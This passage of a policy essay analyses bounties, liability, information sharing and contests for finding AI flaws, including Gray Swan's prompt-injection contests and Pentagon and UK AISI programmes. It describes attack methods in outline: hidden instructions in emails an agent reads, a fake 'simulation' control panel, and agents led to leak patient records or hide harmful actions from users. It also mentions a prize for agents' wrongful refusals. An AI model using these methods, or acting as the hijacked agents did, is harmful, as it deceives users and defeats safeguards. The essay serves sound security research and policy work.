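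A July 2026 comparison favours his side. FAR AI, which Gleave runs, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and an attacker could get through Grok's weakest defence for $24. Google can afford better safeguards, so a lack of money does not explain its result.

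The comparison measures safeguards, not spending on bounties, and FAR AI has a stake in the subject because it tests models for developers, including OpenAI. Still, the two companies with the best results both pay for universal jailbreaks. The bounties may have helped, or companies that worry more about weapons may simply spend more on both bounties and safeguards. Either way, commercial incentives have left at least two large developers with safeguards that are easy to break. Public rankings could strengthen those incentives by giving customers some of the information they lack.

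Liability reaches further than the market because it protects people who never bought the product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. A company that released a model without reasonable safeguards might have to pay for what a criminal did with it. But courts could disagree, since some have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse that the makers could foresee.

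Victims also have to show that the developer's conduct caused their loss. Someone who loses her bank password to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Other harms, such as interference in an election, are hard to classify as injury or property damage.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability gives it good reason to prevent a $10m accident but too little to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose an attack causes $1 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $100bn. Even if every victim wins in court, the company can pay only 10% of the damage. If the victims have a 30% chance of winning, its expected payment is 3% of the damage.

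The law is unsettled even for harm to a chatbot's own users, where the causal chain is shorter. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but the parties settled before the court decided them. Developers nevertheless take the threat of liability seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI, though the company later backed away from the bill.

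Government pressure can work faster. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and made it much less secretive than its biology bounty. The channel pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in secrecy to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. This is plausible, although a biology jailbreak may also be more dangerous to publish.

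### Sharing findings between companies

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on another's. If the developer that paid for the report shares it, other developers benefit without paying.

The main arrangement for sharing such information between companies is a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025 by the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement as covering flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their safeguards.

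Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements. The Forum has not published how many findings members shared or what changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell what share of hunters' reports members pass on.

When members share findings, all of them benefit from each one, but only the company that funded the search pays for it. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $60,000 to each of the six members and would cost $100,000 to find. Finding it would be worth $360,000 to the group, but no single member would pay for the search. The agreement may even slightly weaken the incentive to search, since each company can wait for another to pay. To solve this problem, the members would have to share the cost as well.

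The agreement also leaves out many developers, including the makers of Grok and DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies. A separate industry group led by the AI chipmaker Nvidia has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

Regulators get less information. The Frontier Model Forum is still exploring what it could share with governments, and it warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or giving their rivals an advantage. Google "aims to" tell the authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but that would cover very few jailbreaks. Anthropic went further in June 2026, when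 it promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, though both companies' commitments are voluntary.

### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for flaws that affect several developers. They examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and government agencies, as well as public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before presenting FLARE-AI at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

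The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, but only three of those eight belonged to developers, and a developer whose policy allows coordination may not routinely warn its rivals.

The hunter therefore has to find each developer's form, work out whether the flaw she found is in scope and enter much the same information again. The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If she gives up after the first form, the other developers may never hear about the flaw.

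FLARE-AI lets someone who has found a flaw write one report and send it to as many recipients as they like. They first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required. The software then produces a machine-readable report, suggests recipients based on the model named in it, and sends it to those the user chooses. Recipients can include developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents.

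This undermines the third premise where it is weakest, because the finding no longer has to go through a company with a reason to keep it private. A central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, and Longpre and colleagues reduce that risk by not storing reports centrally.

The tool cannot make a developer read a report, repair the flaw or pay for it. Its designers have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also conflicts with the best-paid bounties, which require non-disclosure agreements, so a hunter must choose between a possible $50,000 and warning more people about the flaw.

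### Secrecy and public warning

Secrecy can also keep evidence of danger from the public and policymakers. Levermore thought one of the main benefits of a bounty was striking public examples of AI going wrong, which could persuade policymakers to take the risk seriously. He worried that developers would use even a reasonable policy of withholding dangerous details as an excuse to publish nothing.

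The case for secrecy is strongest before a flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more openness, agree that a hunter should not post a powerful jailbreak on social media while it still works. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for help with designing explosives and planning attacks.

Two of Levermore's interviewees disagreed about how much harm a bounty could do by spreading methods. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, worried that hunters would share techniques that others could use. Alex Rice of HackerOne argued that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find the same techniques anyway, so a bounty mainly improves the chance that someone well-intentioned finds them first. Rice's argument is stronger for governments and criminal gangs than for novices,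 who might never find a jailbreak themselves but could easily copy one.

A developer can resolve much of this disagreement by disclosing that a method existed but keeping the method itself secret, because policymakers don't need the prompt that an attacker would need. OpenAI took a similar approach in its GPT-4 technical report, which included examples of dangerous prompts and answers with some details removed.

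Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but to let hunters describe their work in general terms once the company has repaired the flaw or a fixed period has passed. Hunters could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would be closer to conventional security, where researchers traditionally stayed silent for a few months while the company made repairs. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has brokered such arrangements between researchers and software companies since 1988.

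A deadline puts less pressure on an AI developer, though. A biology jailbreak that still works after 90 days is as dangerous to publish as it was on the first day, and the developer knows that a responsible hunter will not publish it. Publishing the number of unrepaired jailbreaks would be safer, but the public would have to trust whoever judged their severity. At present the developer usually judges it and has a reason to understate it.

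Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics. Participating developers would fund the rewards. A common severity scale would make the statistics easier to compare. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

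Some hunters also refuse to sign strict secrecy agreements, and many publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, so the developer learns of the flaws at the same time as everyone else.

### Reasons not to look

Companies may sometimes prefer not to learn about a flaw, because once a developer has a report on file, it can no longer easily argue that harm from it was unforeseeable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warn that a record of risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

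In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the maker of Grok, with screenshots including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The essay suggests that fear of liability may be one reason, but one unanswered email is weak evidence of a legal strategy. An overworked or badly organised safety team would also explain the lack of a reply.

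*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, provides more direct evidence of reluctance. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, their boss hinted that the defending team should win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Testers at other companies may have had different experiences, but this account shows how a manager can discourage findings without forbidding testing.

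Developers have also made it risky for outsiders to study their systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. A company may not intend to suppress research, since a researcher who asks for dangerous information looks much like an attacker, but the suspension limits what the company learns either way.

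Whether a company is better off not knowing about a flaw depends partly on whether it can repair it. In another invented example, a flaw has a 2% chance of causing harm. If it does, the chance that a court holds the company liable for $50m is 20% if the company never knew about the flaw and 60% if it knew and did nothing. The expected liability is therefore $200,000 (0.02 × 0.2 × $50m) if the company doesn't know about the flaw and $600,000 if it knows but cannot repair it. A successful repair removes the liability, so the company is better off knowing only if its chance of repairing the flaw is above two-thirds.

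Courts can change this calculation by penalising ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to red-team its system can itself be evidence of negligence, especially once such testing is an industry best practice. If that raised an ignorant company's chance of liability from 20% to 40%, the company would be better off knowing about a flaw whenever its chance of repairing it was above one-third. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further and argues that documenting how a company manages risks can make its models safer and reduce its costs. American courts ask whether a company's practice was reasonable, so a developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals did not look for flaws either.

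This gives companies a reason to do some testing, but not necessarily to run a bounty. A developer that hires a red team can choose what the team tests and keep a record of its own diligence, but it has much less control over what many outside participants might report through a bounty.

### Which flaws the argument fits

| Flaw | Speed of repair | Who bears the harm | Use to others | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
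| Leak of the company's own secrets | Often quick | Mainly the company | Small | Poor |
| Hijacked agent that exposes a customer's data | Varies | Customers, then the company | Considerable | Partial |
| Universal jailbreak on weapons | Often quick with a classifier | Mainly outsiders | Large | Good, except on repair |
| Bias | Usually slow | Users and outsiders | Large if developers share training data | Good |
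| Deception or an unexpected dangerous capability | Usually slow | Potentially everyone | Large | Very good |

The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured how much of the value of each kind of report goes to the company. They fit most of what developers do. OpenAI pays for reports of leaks of its secrets. The large developers pay for reports of attacks on customers' data, because a customer who loses data can complain, sue or leave. None of the large developers' current public bounties has a separate category for bias or deception.

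Weapons jailbreaks fit the argument awkwardly, because the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, yet Anthropic and OpenAI pay more for these jailbreaks than for most other AI flaws. But the argument is only that companies will pay too little, and a reward of $50,000 could still be far below what the finding is worth to the public. These rewards show that a company will sometimes pay well for a flaw that mainly endangers other people, at least when it can repair the flaw, needs evidence that its safeguards work and fears what a government might do if they fail.

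## Contests run by intermediaries and paid for by several developers

Developers can share the cost of finding flaws by sponsoring a contest together. In the earlier example, a jailbreak was worth $60,000 to each of six companies but cost $100,000 to find, so none of them alone would pay for the search. If all six split the bill equally, each pays less than $17,000.

Several developers fund the contest, and a separate company or group, the intermediary, usually runs it. The intermediary builds the tasks, recruits the hunters, judges their attacks and passes the results to the developers. It often provides the platform as well.

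### Gray Swan's Arena

The main example is the Arena, an online platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company from Pittsburgh. Two of its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, are researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The Arena opened in September 2024 with a jailbreaking contest in which 631 people attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024). Fredrikson, the chief executive, recalled that hunters could often break open-source models from Chinese developers within minutes, while clever hunters needed up to about a day to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Kahn, 2026).

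| Contest | Prizes | Sponsors | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, September–October 2024 | $40,000 | – | 631 | 100,000 | – |
| Agents, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | $40,000 | Several developers, UK AI Security Institute | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 (3.2%) |
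| Indirect prompt injection, from October 2026 | $300,000 | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI | – | – | – |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the second contest, in which 22 models ran simulated agents. In one of its 44 scenarios, hunters had to get an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to get a drug company's sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal price. Every model failed repeatedly. Hiding instructions in material the agent would read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for typing them into the chat.

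The organisers divided the prizes so that people of different ability had a reason to take part. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half the money went to those with the most successes, and $45,000 was to be shared among all successful attacks. Another $25,800 rewarded the first person to achieve every goal on a given model, and $5,000 went to newcomers. The remaining $10,000 was for finding harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. That last prize is unusual, and it helps developers learn when their safeguards are too strict, which they would not learn by paying only for jailbreaks.

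The late-2025 contest covered only indirect prompt injection, or hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). For example, a spoofed marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave that message out of the summary of urgent mail.

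Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not estimates of how often real attacks work, because hunters could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that some of them use around their models. Even so, an attack that works once in 200 tries is a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

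Gray Swan has repeated the prompt-injection contest several times. The version it launched with the redesigned Arena on 20 October 2026 is its largest contest so far and uses "production agent harnesses", according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to its files, browser and other tools, so this contest is closer to testing the products people use. Reflection AI, the developer that published the report, is both sponsoring the contest and entering its own model, Beam. If the four sponsors contributed equally, each paid $75,000 in prizes, slightly more than twice Anthropic's top reward for a single universal jailbreak.

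### What the sponsors get

Contests produce attacks very cheaply. Prizes came to about 10 cents per attempt in the spring 2025 contest and 15 cents in the late-2025 one, and averaged about $86 per participant in both. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios and running the models, but hunters still appear to subsidise the sponsors with a good deal of poorly paid work.

Developers also learn from the contest how they compare with each other. If a company's own bounty shows that hunters need 27 hours to break its model, the company can't tell whether that is good unless the same people have tried its rivals' models on the same tasks. After the late-2025 contest, anyone could see that attacks had succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. Google's next model did better, though perhaps not because of the contest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a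 selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

However, sponsors do not all receive the same data. Gray Swan gave each partner the attacks on that partner's models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave the complete data to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the software for running the scenarios. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had not worked on any closed model.

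Under this division, developers with weak safeguards do not receive the attacks that would be most useful to them. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. Google would therefore learn more from the few attacks on Opus than from many of the attacks on weaker models, but only Anthropic, Gray Swan and the two governments receive the Opus attacks. Google could ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set, which would show how often the attacks succeed.

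The restriction may be necessary. Anthropic would be less willing to sponsor a contest that gave its competitors working attacks on its best model, and publishing those attacks would help criminals. But sponsors therefore share the cost of the search without fully sharing the findings. The ranking is a public good, since everyone can read it. The attacks are closer to what economists call a club good, which its owners can withhold from people who have not paid, except that each sponsor sees only the attacks on its own models.

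The number of successful attacks can also exaggerate how much sponsors learn. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not attacks that differed by a few words. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63, all from one person, who told models that they were in a simulation and gave them a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 63 attacks therefore amount to one discovery, though an important one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may contain many repeats of the same one.

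An organiser can use prizes to encourage variety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a human contest in which the best hunter earned $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt, and others could "steal" that prize by finding a shorter one. A hunter who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep working on the attack, and the organisers learned which parts of it mattered.

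### What the intermediary gets

Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announced the investment and said the company had more than 20 customers. Besides the Arena, Gray Swan has Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour by models and agents, and Shade, which attacks them automatically. Link says that the Arena has produced more than a million attack records and that Gray Swan uses them to train the models behind both products.

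Gray Swan had told hunters in the rules of the 2025 agent contest that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks" and that they were directly helping developers. The two statements are compatible if Gray Swan kept that contest's data separate, or if the promise covered only that contest. But the Arena's general terms, in a copy from June 2025, already gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share any entry for any purpose. A hunter who took part mainly to make AI safer should probably assume that she is also contributing to a commercial product.

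The data can make a contest worthwhile for the intermediary even if the sponsors do not cover its full cost. Suppose a contest costs $400,000 and the sponsors pay $300,000. If the intermediary uses the attack data to earn another $150,000 in profit from security products, it comes out $50,000 ahead without needing a donor to cover the $100,000 gap.

Gray Swan also earns income from private testing. It runs private arenas for leading developers, sometimes with models that have no guardrails, and admits only vetted hunters who sign non-disclosure agreements. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan also offers customers contests on topics they choose, comparisons with other companies' models, and findings they can cite when they release a model. Anthropic's own bounty also gives it findings to cite, but Gray Swan's customers have the advantage that an outside company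 did the testing.

Public contests help Gray Swan find people for this private work. In the 2025 contest, the ten hunters with the most successful attacks were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan's weekly practice challenges, called *Proving Ground*, offer points and a public profile, which the company promotes as a way to win paid work. The challenges also give the company more attacks between the large contests.

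### How many people can do this work

Gray Swan usually puts the Arena's community at about 15,000 people, although its *Research-First AI Security* claims more than 23,000. The lower figure counts members of a Discord group, many of whom may not be testing anything. One set of results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's public record of its tests, covers 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke a model.

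Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The best hunter on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Hijacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the hunter has to understand the agent's tools and plant something where the agent will look. Fredrikson said the community had not shrunk, but "definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested. The new Arena offers beginner challenges and training certificates.

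Low pay is another likely reason. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he enjoyed seeing models fail. That may be enough to motivate someone to spend an evening attacking a chatbot, but it is a weak incentive to learn how to attack a complicated agent.

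A joint contest reduces competition between developers for skilled hunters, since one hunter can attack several companies' models in the same afternoon. But the $300,000 contest competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own bounties for hunters' time.

### Other intermediaries

HackerOne and Bugcrowd run a more traditional business, in which the developer pays for everything, receives the findings and decides whether the hunter may publish them. Nobody else can use this arrangement to test a product without its developer's consent. Each platform hosts schemes for many developers but has no general right to show one company what hunters found at another, so the costs and findings of each scheme stay with a single developer.

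Huntr does not need a developer's consent, because it covers open-source machine-learning software that anyone can download and examine. Protect AI, a security company, took over the platform in 2023 and paid the rewards itself. Maintainers get each report before publication so that they can fix the flaw. Protect AI paid partly for commercial reasons, since it sold products that protect companies from such flaws and could use the findings to improve them. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Protect AI in 2025.

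In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that a government or a philanthropist could pay bounties for flaws in popular open-source AI software. Huntr shows that a security company may do it for profit. Its hunters find flaws in code that thousands of businesses use, and the company can sell protection to all of them. This works less well for flaws that endanger the public but not those businesses.

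Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays for jailbreaks and prompt injections that work on other companies' models. Mozilla reports each flaw to the affected developer, and sells testing tools and threat information to businesses that use AI. The programme doesn't need the developer's money or consent, but the developer can ignore the report. Mozilla also has a reason to favour flaws that its customers will pay to hear about.

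HackAPrompt was closer to an academic project. Learn Prompting, an educational website, held the first contest in 2023, with OpenAI among several corporate sponsors. Participants sent more than 600,000 prompts to try to make two OpenAI models and one open-weight Google model ignore their instructions, and the organisers published the prompts. By 2025 Gray Swan was much more cautious about publishing successful attacks, probably because agents can do more damage than a chatbot that says the wrong thing.

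The largest exercise of 2023 took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Three non-commercial groups organised it, with support from the White House. Over two and a half days, about 2,200 people tried to find faults in eight models supplied by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The best participants won graphics cards rather than cash. The event was good for publicity and showed that the public could take part, but each person had less than an hour, far too little time to get past a strong safeguard today.

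| Intermediary | Who pays the hunters | Who receives the findings | Does the developer have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public Arena | Mostly several developers, sometimes with a government institute | Gray Swan, and each partner for its own models; in late 2025, two governments received everything | Not as a sponsor |
| HackerOne and Bugcrowd | The developer that runs the scheme | That developer | Yes |
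| Huntr | The security company that owns it | The owner and the software's maintainers, then the public | No |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | Mozilla, which tells the affected developer | No |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Several companies, including OpenAI | The public | OpenAI was a sponsor; Google's model was open |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Mostly unpaid, with hardware as prizes | The organisers and developers, then partly the public | Yes |

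Schemes paid for by developers depend on the developers' goodwill, while those that sell protection to users of AI do not need developers' consent. Gray Swan's Arena is an exception in one respect. Dziemian and colleagues ranked models from xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba without naming any of these companies as partners, so refusing to pay may not keep a developer out of the rankings.

### When the sponsor's own model competes

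Anthropic, whose models did best in the late-2025 contest, had proposed it and commented on its design. The paper that ranked the models had co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none from Google, whose model did worst. This could give the impression that the sponsors had arranged a contest they would win.

The details of the contest make that unlikely. Gray Swan gave each model a random name for each participant, so participants did not know whose model they were attacking. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, which left little room for a judge to favour anyone. The British and American institutes commented on the scoring. Meta helped to build the scenarios, but SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, was not among the strongest. Grok 4, from xAI, did well when Gray Swan reran the collected attacks.

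Having several sponsors helps protect a contest from rules that favour one developer. A rule that made Claude look better than Gemini and GPT, for example, would give Google and OpenAI a reason to object. A company that runs its own bounty chooses the questions and sets the pass mark with no rival sponsors to object.

Rivals do share some interests, though. All would prefer tasks that make the whole industry look responsible, and none gains from paying hunters to look for a flaw that nobody knows how to repair. Shared rules can prevent one sponsor from cheating another, but they do not ensure that the sponsors choose the right subject. For instance, none of the four contests in the first table offered prizes for bias.

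FAR AI's comparison of jailbreak defences, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives some support to the rankings. It also placed Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Google, but it put Grok last or close to it, while an earlier Grok model had proved fairly robust in Gray Swan's contest. The two tests covered different models and flaws, so their results don't contradict each other.

Gray Swan has the more serious conflict of interest, because it ranks companies that are also its customers. A developer that dislikes its ranking can take its private testing elsewhere. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a set of independence rules for AI evaluators on this ground. It describes a fictional evaluator who worries that a bad report will mean no invitation to do the next one. Rules about shareholdings and past jobs cannot remove that worry, because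 it concerns future work.

Gray Swan also has a personal link to OpenAI, a company it tests. Its chief scientist, Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, according to Pulse Augur's summary of an interview with the founders. Gray Swan sells a training method that makes models' safeguards harder to remove, and the December 2026 changelog of its tracker lists results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that the company is ranking its own work alongside its customers'.

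Gray Swan says it publishes every result, and its tracker had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. In its November contest, hunters' success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the public contests, a customer's poor result would be visible, and dropping it from the table would be hard to hide. But a developer can still learn about its models' worst problems in a private arena, under a non-disclosure agreement, and decide what to cite.

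Other evaluators disclose their finances. *Independence and Transparency Policy*, published by Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, with none from the companies themselves. Transluce also promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation. The share of revenue that comes from developers matters more for Gray Swan, since developers pay it directly. A company that earned 80% of its revenue from developers might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed one of them, because losing that customer could do it more harm than if the share were 10%.

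The British and American government institutes are in the best position to check whether the ranking holds for each company's current models. They have all the attacks from the late-2025 contest, including those that Gray Swan keeps from rival sponsors and the public, and can rerun them. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has described such contests as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

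## Philanthropic and government money

Governments and charities have paid bug hunters directly for finding AI flaws in only a few known cases, and those were small. More often, they have paid for tests, funded research or supported places to report problems.

An exact count is difficult because grant records usually list only the recipient and a general purpose. A nonprofit may spend part of a grant on rewards without the record showing it.

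### The Pentagon's bias bounty

The clearest example of public money spent on finding model flaws is the bias bounty that the US Department of Defense opened on 29 January 2024. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported total prizes of $24,000, less than half of what OpenAI now offers for one biology jailbreak. Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI ran the contest for the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Participants had to think of plausible military uses for an open-source chatbot and show that its answers favoured or discriminated against a legally protected group.

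The winner, a GitHub employee who gives his name only as Keith, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024). The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, in which most of the money went to the top three. Keith submitted 150 findings. In his tests, the model discriminated against pregnant women, and when he asked which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose those led by men with English names.

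To prove bias, Keith held most of a task constant and varied one factor. He also showed that the results were reproducible: in one test, the model chose the same three people out of five in ten consecutive runs. There are ten possible trios, so if the model had chosen at random, the chance of the last nine choices all matching the first would have been one in a billion. But repetition is weaker evidence of bias than a choice that changes when only a candidate's sex changes, because a model can repeat itself for harmless reasons, such as settings that make it give the same answer to the same prompt.

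Keith found triage frustrating. Staff rejected some findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", and rejected others because the client saw no bias, without explaining why. Several findings that had already passed triage became "Not Applicable" after he asked for their priority to be corrected. He accepted that the organisers were doing something new and had no agreed scale for judging bias. This is only one account, but Keith won, so he had less reason than most to complain.

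The department was acting mainly as a buyer. Its Responsible AI division told MeriTalk that it wanted the department's AI systems, and the settings they run in, to be safe, secure, reliable and free of bias. A buyer that cannot repair a model can still use a report to choose a different model or to decide which decisions to keep the model away from.

The department got something different for its money from its first bounty for ordinary software, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. According to the Belfer Center, that pilot cost $150,000 and produced 138 valid reports, or about $1,090 per report. The department fixed all the reported flaws within little more than a month of the pilot's end.

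The U.S. Congress sought a broader scheme for AI in Section 1542 of its *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), part of the annual defence law. The section gave the Chief Digital and AI Officer 180 days, subject to available funds, to develop a bug bounty for the general-purpose generative models that the department was adopting. The officer "may carry out" the programme but is not required to. Congress also told the department to allow for the bounty in its contracts where appropriate, which could give hunters access to a supplier's model without a separate negotiation.

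The bias bounty opened only 38 days after the law took effect, so the department had probably planned it already.

A later exercise seems to have offered no rewards. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* describes a test that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran for the department. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The announcement mentions a "financial bounty" only for an exercise in spring 2024, and says that such tests attract people who may later benefit from the systems. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme was also meant to bring in a wide range of perspectives and disciplines. Unlike a stranger testing a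 chatbot from home, military clinicians usually have both a salary and an interest in the result.

### Britain pays for tests

In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a "bounty" that paid for tests instead of reports of flaws. It asked outsiders to build evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also asked for agent scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. Applicants with a promising evaluation design received £2,000 for computing costs. If the finished evaluation met the institute's criteria, they could expect £3,000 to £15,000, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development.

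By comparison, hunters in Anthropic's first jailbreak scheme earned an average of about $20 an hour. The institute's bounty was closer to a commission, since staff approved the idea and gave feedback before the applicant finished the work. The institute wanted to be sure that its tests covered the full range of risks, and it can reuse a good test on later models.

Its contracts follow the same pattern. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement register, lists a payment of about £161,000 for red teaming by human experts. A later Contracts Finder notice from that year records £440,000 for Gray Swan to build hacking exercises and tests of how easily attackers can bypass AI agents' safeguards. In July 2025, the science ministry awarded a £5m contract, twice the initial estimate, for research and evaluations on the institute's behalf. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber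 and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names the winner as Rethink Priorities UK, the British branch of the organisation that had published Levermore's study of bounties two years earlier.

According to the same notice, the institute's mission is to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That gives it a reason to pay for independent findings even when the developer has already tested the model and does not intend to share the results.

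The institute has come closest to funding rewards by sponsoring Gray Swan's contests alongside developers. It also gives research grants through its Challenge Fund, a £5m programme offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports that the fund attracted more than a hundred applications in three months. The institute then switched to monthly payments so that researchers would not have to wait until the end of a project to be paid.

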